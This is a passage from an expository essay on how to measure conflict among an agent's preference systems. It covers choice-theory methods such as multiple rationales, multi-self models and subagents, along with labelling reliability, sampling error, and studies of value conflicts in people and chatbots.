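These results support the use of explanations less than they seem to. The ranking from points alone was a weak baseline because the starting table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so that value scored 100 for everybody and came first, or tied for first, however people divided their points. The evaluators had also read the explanations, so it is unsurprising that methods based on explanations came closer to their judgements. Finally, the two evaluators agreed on only 122 (45%) of the 269 comparisons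 they both made.

The rule that explanations outrank choices rests on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something is partly treating it as a reason when deliberating. If people choose by deliberating about their values, those values should appear in their explanations. But some explanations are rationalisations. The lecturer who drifted to the left could have given a sensible explanation that didn't mention his students' faces. Even someone who did deliberate may leave out a value because it seems too obvious to mention.

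So the rule is reasonable for a value a person names, but it is a much weaker reason to demote a value she leaves out. A better test would be to ask the participants, as Liscio and colleagues recommend, or to see which ranking better predicts how they divide points among new policies.

It is also unclear how often the choices and explanations really disagreed. Liscio and colleagues found an average distance of 8 between each person's two rankings, on a scale where a complete reversal of the five values scores 20. But if the points rank all five values without ties, a person whose explanations mention none of them scores 10. Many participants wrote little, so much of the distance could come from values they didn't mention. In a simulation, asking the people with the largest distances first for corrected value labels worked no better than choosing people at random.

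Another problem for counting conflicts is that the table of links records only the values that support a policy, not those that count against it, as Liscio and colleagues acknowledge. If an observer assessed each policy separately, no two values could be opposed, and everyone's conflict rate would be zero. Comparing policies avoids this. Large-scale energy generation in a few places is linked to nature but not leadership, and leaving matters to the market is linked to leadership but not nature, so the two values favour different policies. But the combined method reduced the number of links from 21 to an average of 15.7. If it removes the link between nature and large-scale generation, nature no longer favours either policy and the conflict is not counted.

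### Partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment, has suggested starting from *partial preferences*, each of which compares two situations that differ in only one respect. The observer finds a partial preference by asking a short hypothetical question in several phrasings. The average strength of the answers is the preference's mean weight, and their standard deviation shows how much the strength varies with the phrasing.

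Armstrong's example is an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. It prefers a red cube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers the right bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, each with a weight of 12. These weights are slightly inconsistent, because the two preferences involving the floor add up to 24 rather than 20.

Armstrong's procedure finds the values that minimise the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the weight of its preference. It places the right bin 10.46 above the floor and the wrong bin 10.46 below it, a compromise between 12 and 10 (half of 20). For blue eggs, the weights are 17, 9 and 9, and each bin is 8.60 from the floor.

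The result is again a single utility function, but an observer can stop before the last step, while the partial preferences are still separate, even where they contradict each other. The observer could group them by whether they concern cubes, eggs or keeping objects off the conveyor belt, and treat each group as a preference system.

Stopping early also keeps a record of where the agent has no preference. The robot doesn't care whether an egg is on the belt or the floor, though it dislikes the belt carrying objects towards the exit. To put everything on one scale, Armstrong's procedure makes the average position on the belt equal to the floor. An egg at the start of the belt then scores 2, which ranks it above an egg on the floor, although the robot never expressed that preference in its answers. With separate systems, the observer can enter a 0 for no preference.

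The weights also keep very faint preferences from counting too much. The robot prefers some floor tiles to others with a weight of 0.001. In a table of plus and minus ones, this would count as much as a preference with a weight of 20. An observer using such a table could avoid the problem by entering a 0 unless the mean weight is well above zero and large compared with its spread. If a preference has a mean weight of 1 and a spread of 3, a change of phrasing might easily reverse it.

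The example shows how the arithmetic works, but not that the method works on real agents. Armstrong invented the robot because he couldn't find a suitable real one, and he assumed that machine learning would correctly recognise which questions were variants of each other. People may also struggle to report strengths on a consistent scale when some of their concerns matter thousands of times more than others. Someone also still has to decide which partial preferences belong to the same system.

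### Systems missing from the list

Whichever method the observer uses, the results can't show a conflict with a preference system that isn't on the list. The energy study left out 13 of the 18 values its annotators found. Someone torn between cost and one of those 13 would appear to care about cost and feel no conflict over it.

The table shows how much leaving one system off the list can change the results for Ruth's hundred actions. It compares the full list with the three lists that each omit one system.

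| Systems on the list | Judged pairs | Opposed pairs | Conflict rate | Actions with an opposed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, kindness, thrift | 120 | 60 | 50% | 50 |
| Honesty, kindness | 80 | 30 | 38% | 30 |
| Kindness, thrift | 30 | 20 | 67% | 20 |
| Honesty, thrift | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

Omitting any one system lowers both the number of opposed pairs and the number of actions with a conflict. The conflict rate can rise or fall, because the omission also removes judged pairs. Without kindness, the only judged pairs left are those for the ten polite lies, and all of them are opposed. An observer with that list would report that Ruth's systems always conflict, but would miss 40 of the 50 actions that involved a conflict. A conflict rate from an incomplete list is therefore not a safe lower bound.

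Sometimes Ruth's behaviour will show that the list is too short. Suppose she keeps quiet when honesty, kindness and thrift all favour speaking up. She may have made a mistake if this happens once, but if it happens whenever a friend is likely to get angry, she probably has another preference system, such as a wish to avoid scenes.

A preference system that is always overridden doesn't leave this kind of clue. If Ruth longs for an evening alone but goes out every time a friend asks, her actions fit the list of three, and the observer misses a conflict every time. Asking her would help only if she knows about the longing and is willing to admit it. An observer can also try to infer preference orderings from her choices without naming them first, but this can reveal a hidden ordering only if it affects some of those choices.

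## Recovering unknown preference orderings from choices

If Ruth sometimes gives in to her longing for an evening alone, an observer may be able to detect that longing even though it isn't on the list. The observer looks for a set of preference orderings that could have produced her choices. This requires choices from several *menus*, or sets of available options.

### The fewest orderings that fit

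Suppose Ruth picks an outing each Saturday from whatever is available. Call a walk *x*, a film *y* and a concert *z*. Over several weeks she makes four choices:

- from *x* and *y*, she picks *x*;
- from *x* and *z*, she picks *x*;
- from *y* and *z*, she picks *y*;
- from all three, she picks *y*.

No single ordering fits her choices, because she picks the walk when only the walk and the film are available, but picks the film when there is also a concert. This violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that an agent who picks an option from a menu also picks it from any smaller menu that includes it. If an agent picks exactly one option from every possible menu, a single ordering explains its choices if and only if they meet this condition.

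Two orderings are enough to explain Ruth's choices. The ordering *x* > *y* > *z* explains her choices from the three smaller menus, and *y* > *x* > *z* explains her choice from the full menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, propose looking for the smallest set of orderings such that each choice is the best available under at least one of them. They use the number of orderings as a guide to how good the explanation is, with fewer being better.

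The size matters because a large enough set can explain anything. If there are *N* options, an observer can write *N* orderings, each with a different option at the top, and account for every choice after the fact. Kalai and colleagues prove that *N* - 1 orderings always suffice:

1. Take any option *b* that the agent does not pick from the full menu.
2. For each of the other *N* - 1 options, write an ordering that puts that option at the top and *b* just below it.
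3. If the agent picks an option other than *b*, the ordering with that option at the top explains the choice.
4. If the agent picks *b*, the menu must lack at least one option. The ordering with the missing option at the top makes *b* the best of those available.

With three options, the bound is two, so two orderings can explain any choices Ruth makes about her Saturdays. An observer who finds that two are enough therefore learns only that one ordering cannot explain her choices.

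A longer list of options gives a better test. Kalai and colleagues consider every possible *choice function*, a rule that specifies one pick from each menu. As the number of options, *N*, grows, the share of choice functions that fewer than *N* - 1 orderings can explain shrinks towards zero. Fewer orderings suffice only if there is some option that the agent never picks from any of a large number of menus, and a choice function drawn at random would almost certainly assign that option to at least one of them. For 20 options, their formula implies that fewer than 19 orderings can explain at most about one choice function in 600.

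This result means that if someone's choices among 20 options fit two orderings, the fit is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It doesn't mean that a typical person needs 19 orderings, because real agents don't choose at random. The result also assumes that we observe a choice from every menu, and 20 options form 1,048,575 menus. An observer who has seen only ten choices needs at most ten orderings to explain them, however strange the choices are, and often far fewer.

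### Orderings that are not preference systems

Even a small set of orderings may not match the agent's preference systems. Kalai and colleagues calculate how many orderings their method needs for several ways of choosing. The table applies their results to particular numbers of options.

| How the agent chooses | Orderings needed |
|---|---|
| Steak if frog's legs are on the menu, otherwise chicken | 2 |
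| The most moral option, unless it costs the agent too much, and then the most selfish | Usually 2 |
| The most moral option if it is moral enough, otherwise the most selfish | 1 |
| The best job candidate from whichever of five fields has the most candidates | 5 |
| The second-cheapest of up to 16 wines | 4 |
| The middle candidate on a left-right scale, from up to 100 candidates | 41 to 91 |

Luce and Raiffa described the steak example in 1957. The usual explanation is that a restaurant serving frog's legs probably has a good chef, so the customer can trust it to cook a steak well. The two orderings reflect different beliefs about the kitchen, and the customer's tastes have not changed and do not conflict.

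The two moral agents differ only in when they give up on morality. The first gives up when acting morally requires too much sacrifice, and its choices usually need two orderings to explain. The second gives up when even the most moral option is not moral enough. A single ordering explains its choices by ranking all sufficiently moral options first, by morality, and then the rest by selfishness. An observer using this method would therefore usually infer different numbers of orderings for the two agents, although both care about morality and about themselves.

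The recruiter has a single ranking of candidates, plus a habit of looking first at the most crowded field. The method turns this habit into five orderings. The wine drinker may think that the cheapest bottle is undrinkable, and someone who knew that could explain the choices with one ordering, based on both quality and price. Kalai and colleagues agree that if the description of the options leaves out something the agent cares about, correcting the description is better than adding orderings.

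The voter who picks the middle candidate is the most awkward case for measuring conflict. A natural explanation is that the voter has two opposed concerns, one pulling left and the other right, and balances them in every choice. The method can't represent this balancing because it assigns each choice to a single ordering. It needs at least 41 orderings to reproduce the voter's choices. In a 2001 draft, Kalai and colleagues wrote that their method does not meaningfully explain this way of choosing.

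### Searching for the smallest set

Finding the smallest set of orderings can also take an impractical amount of computation. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) shows that the problem is NP-complete when the observed choices come from an arbitrary collection of menus. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but no known method for finding one stays fast as the problem grows.

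They also show that the problem amounts to sorting choices into groups. When the agent picks one option from each menu, the observer can draw an arrow from choice A to choice B if the option picked in A was available in B but not picked. One ordering can explain a group of choices as long as no path of arrows within it forms a loop. Ruth picked the walk over the film in one choice, but picked the film over the walk from the full menu. Arrows run both ways between those two choices, so they need separate orderings. It is hard to divide many choices into as few loop-free groups as possible.

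Some cases are easier. If one ordering fits all the choices, a computer can find it quickly. It can also quickly find the smallest set for an agent that makes a shortlist by one criterion and then picks from it by another. If the observer has a single pick from every possible menu, Apesteguia and Ballester show that the time needed grows only moderately faster than the amount of data. But each additional option doubles the number of menus, so the time needed still rises steeply as options are added.

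A computer that finds a smallest set of orderings may have found only one of many. For example, five different pairs of orderings explain Ruth's four choices. The table shows how many of the three comparisons between outings the two orderings in each pair differ on.

| One ordering | The other ordering | Opposed comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* > *y* > *z* | *y* > *x* > *z* | 1 of 3 | 33% |
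| *x* > *y* > *z* | *y* > *z* > *x* | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| *x* > *z* > *y* | *y* > *x* > *z* | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| *x* > *z* > *y* | *y* > *z* > *x* | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| *z* > *x* > *y* | *y* > *x* > *z* | 3 of 3 | 100% |

If the observer treats the two orderings as preference systems and gives each comparison equal weight, Ruth's conflict rate could be 33%, 67% or 100%, because her choices fit all five pairs equally well. Her choices show that the orderings disagree about the walk and the film, but not whether they disagree about anything else.

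A set of orderings also doesn't specify which ordering applies to which menu. In the restaurant example, the customer follows a simple rule, using one ordering when frog's legs are available and the other when they are not. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that much of the explanation's appeal comes from this rule, which their count of orderings does not include. Without such a rule, an observer can't predict what Ruth will pick from a new menu if her two orderings favour different options.

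### Recording every option the agent sometimes picks

More detailed data can remove some of the ambiguity. Kalai and colleagues use a single pick from each menu, but Kopylov (2019), in *Minimal Rationalizations*, uses every option the agent sometimes picks. He also requires these options to be exactly the ones that are best under at least one ordering. The observer can therefore no longer add an ordering to explain a single odd choice and ignore it everywhere else, because its best option on every other menu must also be one the agent sometimes picks.

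The method requires the choices to be *path-independent*. Suppose a couple choosing a holiday first narrow down the European destinations, then compare the ones they kept with the Asian ones. Their choices are path-independent if narrowing down in stages like this always leaves them with the same acceptable destinations as comparing them all at once.

Ruth's Saturday choices violate this condition. Path independence requires that if she sometimes picks the film from all three outings, she also sometimes picks it when the only alternative is a walk, and she never does. Kopylov's method therefore suits an agent whose picks vary when it faces the same menu repeatedly, but not one whose picks depend on what else is on the menu, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues set out to solve.

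Where the condition holds, the search is much faster. If at most *k* orderings are needed, the time grows roughly as *N* to the power *k* + 1, and the observer needs only menus of up to *k* + 1 options. For example, menus of two and three options are enough to find two orderings. Kopylov estimates that a computer could handle ten orderings of about 20 options, or four orderings of about 1,000. The limit on *k* is necessary because it takes very many orderings to describe some simple habits. If there are 20 options in all, it takes 92,378 orderings to describe the choices of an agent that is content with any of the ten best options on a menu.

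The answer is also more often unique. At least 95% of the choice functions that two orderings can explain in Kopylov's sense have only one such explanation, and the share approaches 100% as the number of options grows. With four options, 288 of the 294 do. One exception comes from the orderings *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* and *b* > *a* > *d* > *c*. Both rank *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, so exchanging their bottom halves would not change any choice.

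Kopylov cites Annie Liang's result that when the smallest set in the original method has more than one ordering, it is unique only in a special case where two orderings are exact opposites. His own method's solutions also aren't unique with three or more orderings, because an observer often can't tell how one of them ranks its two worst options. But if the agent has many options, different solutions will almost always agree about any small, fixed group of them.

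The remaining ambiguity does not always prevent an observer from measuring conflict. If an agent has two orderings, they disagree about a pair of options exactly when the agent sometimes picks each option from a menu of just those two. An observer can count such pairs without working out the rest of either ordering. With three orderings, any disagreement must be two against one, so two of the three pairs of orderings are opposed. With four orderings, the amount of conflict can be ambiguous, because a split of three against one produces three opposed pairs of orderings out of six, while an even split produces four.

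This reasoning treats every pick as deliberate. To exclude accidental picks, Kopylov suggests ignoring options that the agent picks less often than some threshold. Suppose a commuter takes a taxi half the time, whether the alternative is a blue bus, a red bus or both. When all three are available, the commuter takes the blue bus 30% of the time and the red bus 20%. With a threshold of 25%, two orderings together explain the choices: taxi > blue > red, and blue > red > taxi. The commuter could plausibly have both orderings if taxis are more convenient on some days and buses on others. With a threshold of 15%, the red bus also counts as a pick from the full menu, and the observer needs three orderings. The number of orderings therefore depends partly on the threshold the observer chooses.

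Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) prove in *Rationalizing Path-Independent Choice Rules* that a single utility function of a particular shape can always produce path-independent choices, so several orderings are not the only way to describe them. In their setting, the agent chooses a set of items, as a firm does when it selects several contracts from those available.

### Allowing for mistakes

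Liang (2019), in *Inference of preference heterogeneity from choice data*, gives a method for estimating the number of orderings when some choices are errors. Assuming a single ordering means treating every choice that doesn't fit it as an error, as some indices of inconsistency do, while explaining every choice means adding orderings to account for the errors. Liang's method therefore assigns a penalty to each ordering and each unexplained choice, then looks for the lowest total.

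She illustrates it with customers who choose among ten main courses. When frog's legs are on the menu, they prefer dishes that are hard to cook, and otherwise they prefer easy ones. They also sometimes choose badly. The best single ordering would explain 47% of their choices on average, and the best two would explain 93%. A third and a fourth would add about three percentage points each, and it would take six to explain practically all the choices.

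The table applies these averages to 1,000 choices, with a cost of 1 for each unexplained choice and three possible costs for each ordering.

| Orderings | Unexplained choices | Total at 10 per ordering | Total at 50 per ordering | Total at 500 per ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 534 | 544 | 584 | **1,034** |
| 2 | 69 | 89 | **169** | 1,069 |
| 3 | 37 | 67 | 187 | 1,537 |
| 4 | 5 | **45** | 205 | 2,005 |
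| 5 | 3 | 53 | 253 | 2,503 |
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |

Two orderings, the correct number, give the lowest total for any penalty between about 32 and 464. Liang recommends checking that an estimate stays the same when the penalty changes slightly, as a correct one should. Stability is a matter of degree, though, because four orderings also give the lowest total for penalties from about 2 to 32.

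Liang proves that, given enough data, a suitable penalty recovers the true number of orderings with high probability. The orderings must differ enough in the observed choices, and the errors must be scattered. A systematic error, such as always misreading the same label, could be mistaken for another ordering. The right penalty also depends on how common errors are and how much the orderings differ, neither of which the observer knows beforehand.

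The method can change the conclusions drawn from real data. Crawford and Pendakur studied 500 households' purchases of different kinds of milk and found that one utility function could explain at most two thirds of the observations, while five orderings could explain them all. Using the method, Liang found that some of the five were probably noise. Those orderings describe differences between households, and applying the method to one person would require many of that person's choices.

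An observer who knows how many orderings there are still doesn't know what they are. Liang shows that even without errors, most sets of orderings produce the same possible choices as some other set. She suggests recovering only those possible choices, the options the agent might deliberately pick from each menu. To recover the orderings, the observer needs extra information about the circumstances of each choice. For example, if Ruth's diary showed which Saturdays followed a tiring week, the observer could fit one ordering to those Saturdays and another to the rest.

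### Several selves in every choice

All these methods assume that each choice follows only one of the agent's orderings. But a person with conflicting preferences may weigh them against each other in every choice, like the voter who balances left against right. Economists describe this with *multi-self models*, in which an agent consists of several selves, each with a utility function, and a rule called an *aggregator* combines them.

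In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz treat a decision as a bargain among a person's selves. They use this model to explain why people tend to choose intermediate options, and why an option becomes more attractive when the menu includes another that is clearly worse than it. Both effects can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, since adding an option that the person doesn't pick can change what she picks.

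In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (an early draft was titled *Revealed Conflicting Preferences*), Ambrus and Rozen (2015) study which choices such models rule out. Their main result is that, without a limit on the number of selves, a model typically has no testable implications, even if a researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine, because some collection of selves would produce whatever choices the agent makes. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use choices to reveal conflict among an agent's preferences.

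In a working-paper version, Ambrus and Rozen summarise their bound on the number of selves as at most five "reasons" for every "mistake". A reason is a self with its own utility function, and a mistake is a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Apart from special cases, and if the aggregator is also assumed to be scale-invariant, the number of selves needed grows no faster than five times the number of mistakes. An agent with three mistakes in its choices would need no more than about 15 selves.

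The figure is an upper limit, so three mistakes don't show that there are 15 selves, or even two. The limit shows how easily a theorist can explain inconsistent behaviour by adding selves. No set of choices could refute a theory that allows five more selves for each new mistake, though some might refute a theory limited to two. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves from another source. Ruth's observer could get it from interviews or from the reasons she gives, although those methods can miss preference systems too.

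### Subagents with a veto

The evidence so far has come from agents that change their picks. *Why Subagents?*, an essay by the AI alignment writer John Wentworth, instead describes an agent that refuses some trades. The agent keeps pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom, and keeps mushroom when offered pepperoni. But it would trade a plain pizza for either, and either for a pizza with both toppings.

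A utility function over pizzas can't describe Wentworth's agent. If the function ranked pepperoni above mushroom, the agent would give up mushroom for pepperoni. If it ranked them equally, the agent would be willing to swap in both directions, at least if someone added a small payment. Instead, the agent sticks with the pizza it has, so it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

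He models it as a committee of two *subagents* that must both agree to any swap. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. Both accept adding either topping to a plain pizza, because neither loses anything. Swapping one topping for the other always makes one subagent worse off, so that subagent vetoes it.

The same construction works for any agent with a finite number of options, as long as its preferences never form a loop. The observer gives each subagent a ranking such that the agent accepts a swap only if no subagent ranks the new option lower. The *order dimension* of the preferences is the smallest number of rankings needed, which is two for the pizzas. Wentworth argued that the model also suits agents whose preferences depend on their history, such as a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York when arriving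 from Philadelphia.

Refused swaps seem to be good evidence of opposed preferences, but they don't determine the conflict rate. Suppose there are four pizzas (plain, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings), which make six pairs. If one subagent cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, both have a preference in just two of the six pairs. They both prefer the pizza with both toppings to the plain one, but they disagree about pepperoni versus mushroom, so the conflict rate is 50%.

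But suppose that both subagents care about both toppings, and one prefers pepperoni to mushroom while the other prefers mushroom to pepperoni. Both rank the plain pizza last and the pizza with everything first. Together they would accept and refuse the same swaps as before. They now both have a preference in all six comparisons and disagree in one, so the conflict rate is 17%. We can tell from the agent's refusals how many comparisons the subagents disagree on, but not in how many only one subagent has a preference.

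Wentworth had claimed that nothing is necessarily wrong with such an agent. He withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?*, having been convinced that an agent with missing preferences can follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off than another available strategy would. Suppose the agent has a small pepperoni pizza, which it can swap for a mushroom pizza and then for a large pepperoni. The subagent that wants pepperoni vetoes the first swap because the mushroom pizza is worse for it. The agent keeps the small pizza, although the large one would be better for one subagent and no worse for the other.

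According to the follow-up, agents of this kind will tend to make commitments that fill in their missing preferences. If the subagents made such commitments, the refusals would stop and the agent would behave as though it had a single ordering, so an observer would see no sign of the subagents. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* replied that the argument depends on a short-sighted veto, in which each subagent judges every swap separately. A committee that looked ahead could approve the two swaps as a package and still refuse to exchange pepperoni for mushroom when no better option would follow.

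Another objection is that the model may count too many agents as having subagents. People who say the mind has subagents usually mean that it has parts which want different things and negotiate with each other. One reader of the original essay pointed out that an agent can fit Wentworth's model merely by lacking some preferences and having no loops. Wentworth answered that avoiding loops is a serious restriction, so the model excludes a great deal of possible behaviour. But the absence of loops is evidence that the agent's preferences are consistent, and doesn't show whether the agent has subagents. An agent might keep whichever pizza it has because two parts of it disagree, because it doesn't know which pizza is better, or because working out the answer would take too long.

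## Classifying outcomes and sampling behaviour

After choosing a list of preference systems, an observer still has to sort the agent's actions into outcome classes and decide which actions to sample. Either decision can change the conflict rate a great deal, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

### How broad to make a class

Ruth's hundred actions fell into four classes: 50 sincere compliments, 20 unwelcome truths, 20 presents and 10 polite lies. Suppose a second observer puts the compliments and the unwelcome truths into one class called "telling a friend the truth". Honesty favours this class, and the observer decides that kindness does too, because most of the 70 remarks please the friend. The 20 pairs from the unwelcome truths no longer count as opposed, which leaves 40 opposed pairs out of 120, and Ruth's conflict rate falls from 50% to 33%.

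The observer could also have decided that kindness is neutral about the merged class, or that it disfavours it.

| Kindness's mark for the merged class | Judged pairs | Opposed pairs | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 120 | 40 | 33% |
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| -1 | 120 | 110 | 92% |

A class that combines compliments with unwelcome truths can't be correctly marked as favoured, disfavoured or neutral for kindness, because kindness favours the compliments and disfavours the unwelcome truths. Merging two classes is harmless only when they have the same mark under every system on the list, so the right breadth for a class depends on the list. For example, an observer measuring only honesty and thrift could safely merge these two classes, because honesty favours both and thrift is neutral about both.

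One way to test a class is to draw a dozen outcomes from it and mark each separately. If the marks differ, the class needs splitting. Finer classes mean more work and more chances to make a mistake. For example, ten preference systems and 40 classes require 400 marks. For a small sample, it may be easier to skip the classes and mark every action individually.

Grouping the preference systems raises the same problem. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,307 values that Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, expresses in conversation, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 266, then 26, then 5 clusters. The 26 clusters form 325 pairs and the 5 form only 10, but comparing clusters can't reveal a conflict between two values in the same cluster. For example, the values include both "patient autonomy" and "team autonomy". If a patient wants one treatment and the hospital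 team wants to follow its own procedure, an observer who has filed both values under "autonomy" will miss the conflict.

To build the hierarchy, Huang and colleagues converted each value's name into numbers representing its meaning and grouped names with similar numbers. A language model then drafted descriptions of the groups, and the researchers reviewed every group by hand. This method suits a catalogue of values, but an observer should be wary of using it to sort outcomes. A sincere compliment and a sincere criticism of the same play are similar in meaning, but an agent that values kindness would favour the compliment and disfavour the criticism.

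### Who assigns the marks

The agent, other people or a language model can assign the marks. Ruth knows best what she considers kind, but if she marks an action after taking it, she may adjust the marks to justify it. It helps to show the labeller both options without revealing which one the agent took. Outside labellers have less reason to flatter her, but they may apply their own idea of kindness instead of hers.

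Whoever the labellers are, at least two of them should mark some of the same outcomes independently. The share of marks on which they agree is a poor guide by itself, because labellers who use one mark most of the time will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ - *p*ₑ) / (1 - *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

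Suppose two people mark 100 of Ruth's outcomes for kindness. Each marks 90 as favoured and 10 as disfavoured, and they agree on 92. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.92 - 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56. Despite the 92% agreement overall, they agree on only six of the 14 outcomes that at least one of them marked as disfavoured. This disagreement is serious because those 14 outcomes produce most of the conflicts between kindness and a system that favours what Ruth did.

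Buyl and colleagues warn that scores of this kind can be misleadingly high or low when one label is much more common than the others. They also describe weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and so suits marks of +1, 0 and -1, and Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of labellers and missing marks. An observer should also calculate the conflict rate separately from each labeller's marks. If one labeller's marks give 30% and another's give 60%, the rate is too uncertain to use, whatever the value of kappa.

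Huang and colleagues used Claude models to identify the values in Claude's conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. Six reviewers then checked the output on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the values listed for Claude in 98.8% of cases, the values listed for users in 93.8%, and the classification of how Claude responded to the user's values in 90%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with each other. The reviewers also saw the models' answers, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they wouldn't have come up with themselves.

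Some of the difficulties concerned which values to count as Claude's. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, religious devotion shapes the text, but it is unclear whether that value belongs to Claude or to the user. Huang and colleagues chose to count such cases, and to count routine helpfulness too. Two labellers could agree on what a conversation contains and still disagree about which values are Claude's.

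### How often 21 principles conflict

Buyl and colleagues record which of two chatbot responses each of 21 principles favours. The principles come from an earlier project on training a language model with public input, and include being helpful, rejecting cruelty, protecting free speech and supporting democracy.

Buyl and colleagues used 2,354 response pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Developers use both datasets to train safer chatbots, and people had already marked which response they preferred in each pair. For each pair and principle, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which response followed the principle better, and let it answer "neither". They asked with the responses in both orders and discarded the cases where the order affected the answer, about 0.7% in HH-RLHF and 3% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

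At least two principles disagreed in between 15% and 20% of the response pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

With this many pairs, sampling error is small, about 1.5 percentage points either way for the first collection and less than one for the second. The choice of principles probably matters more. One principle puts the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare. Their wording makes them likely to conflict whenever both apply. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would leave fewer pairs on which every principle is indifferent, but would probably produce more conflict. Removing controversial principles or making them more specific would do the reverse.

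The 15–20% figure also depends on which conversations they included. They left out the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF because its examples depended more on style and correctness than on balancing broad principles. The figure therefore describes conversations that raise safety questions, and the rate might be very different for others, such as requests for recipes.

The human preferences provide a rough check on the marks. When the principles agreed on one response, people still preferred the other in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but a missing principle or a wrong mark could also explain them. GPT-4o's own preferences went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time in both collections because, as Buyl and colleagues point out, GPT-4o had also supplied the marks. When an agent marks its own options, its choices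 will tend to fit the marks well, whether or not the marks are right.

### How many actions to observe

Half of Ruth's hundred actions involved at least one opposed pair. If her situations were independent of each other, the standard error of that share is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the long-run share is probably between 40% and 60%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many actions. If another agent had a share of 40% after 100 actions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

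The formula fails when the observer sees no conflicts, because it gives a standard error of zero. The observer can instead estimate how high the true share could be before seeing none would be surprising. If the share is *p*, the chance of seeing no conflict in *n* actions is (1 - *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An agent observed for 100 actions without a conflict could therefore have conflicts in about 3% of its actions.

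Repeated situations make both estimates less certain. Suppose Ruth's hundred actions came from 20 evenings, with five actions on each. If she spends an evening with a friend who is fishing for praise, all five may involve the same conflict. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent actions that would be equally informative, is

*n* / (1 + (*m* - 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of actions per evening and *r* is the correlation between actions on the same evening. If *r* is 0.5, the hundred actions are worth only 33, and the interval widens to between 33% and 67%. If all five actions on an evening are always alike, they are worth 20, and even a complete absence of conflict would allow a true share of about 15%.

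Overlapping pairs create a similar problem for the conflict rate. Ten systems that all judge an outcome form 45 judged pairs, so 100 actions produce 4,500. But each system belongs to nine pairs, and a change in its mark affects all nine. Suppose all ten systems agree on 50 of the actions and split five against five on the other 50. The conflict rate is then 28%. Treating the 4,500 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. Treating each action as one observation gives the correct margin, about 5.4 points.

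With only three systems, the difference between counting actions and counting pairs can be negligible. The interval for Ruth's conflict rate is 42% to 58% by actions and 41% to 59% by pairs. It is slightly narrower by actions because each polite lie adds exactly two opposed pairs out of three. The safest method is to resample whole evenings at random many times, calculate the conflict rate each time, and see how much it varies. This accounts for both repeated situations and overlapping pairs.

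### Three kinds of sample

A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but the kind of sample determines what is being estimated. The table compares three samples for Ruth, using the original marks.

| Sample | Conflict rate | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Her own hundred actions | 50% | How often her preference systems clash in the life she leads |
| Each of the four classes once | 67% | How often they clash across the observer's list of classes |
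| Only unwelcome truths and presents | 100% | Nothing about frequency, since the observer chose these classes for their conflicts |

Of these, the agent's own behaviour is the natural choice for finding out how often conflict occurs, and Goetz proposed using it. Psychologists have sampled people's behaviour this way by interrupting them during the day.

Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, gave smartphones to 208 people in and around Würzburg, Germany, and got usable data from 205. Most were students, and their average age was 25. The phones signalled seven times a day, over 14 hours, for a week. At each signal, participants reported whether they had felt a desire in the past half hour, chose its type from a list of 15, and rated how strongly it conflicted with their other goals, from 0 (no conflict) to 4 (very high conflict).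 They also chose the conflicting goals from a list of 20. They answered 92.2% of the signals on average and reported 7,827 desires.

Desires for leisure and sleep conflicted most with other goals, and desires for non-alcoholic drinks least. The conflicting goals most often concerned the use of time (28.9% of the 7,573 reported) and achievement (28.1%). The participants were students, which probably influenced these results. Academic achievement was the most common single goal on the list.

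Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, analysed the same data and concluded that everyday desires are mostly unproblematic. They define conflict as perceiving some reason not to act on a desire. This definition excludes opposed pairs in which a person doesn't notice that a desire conflicts with one of her goals. The method also starts with a desire, so it misses a clash between two duties when the person wants to do neither.

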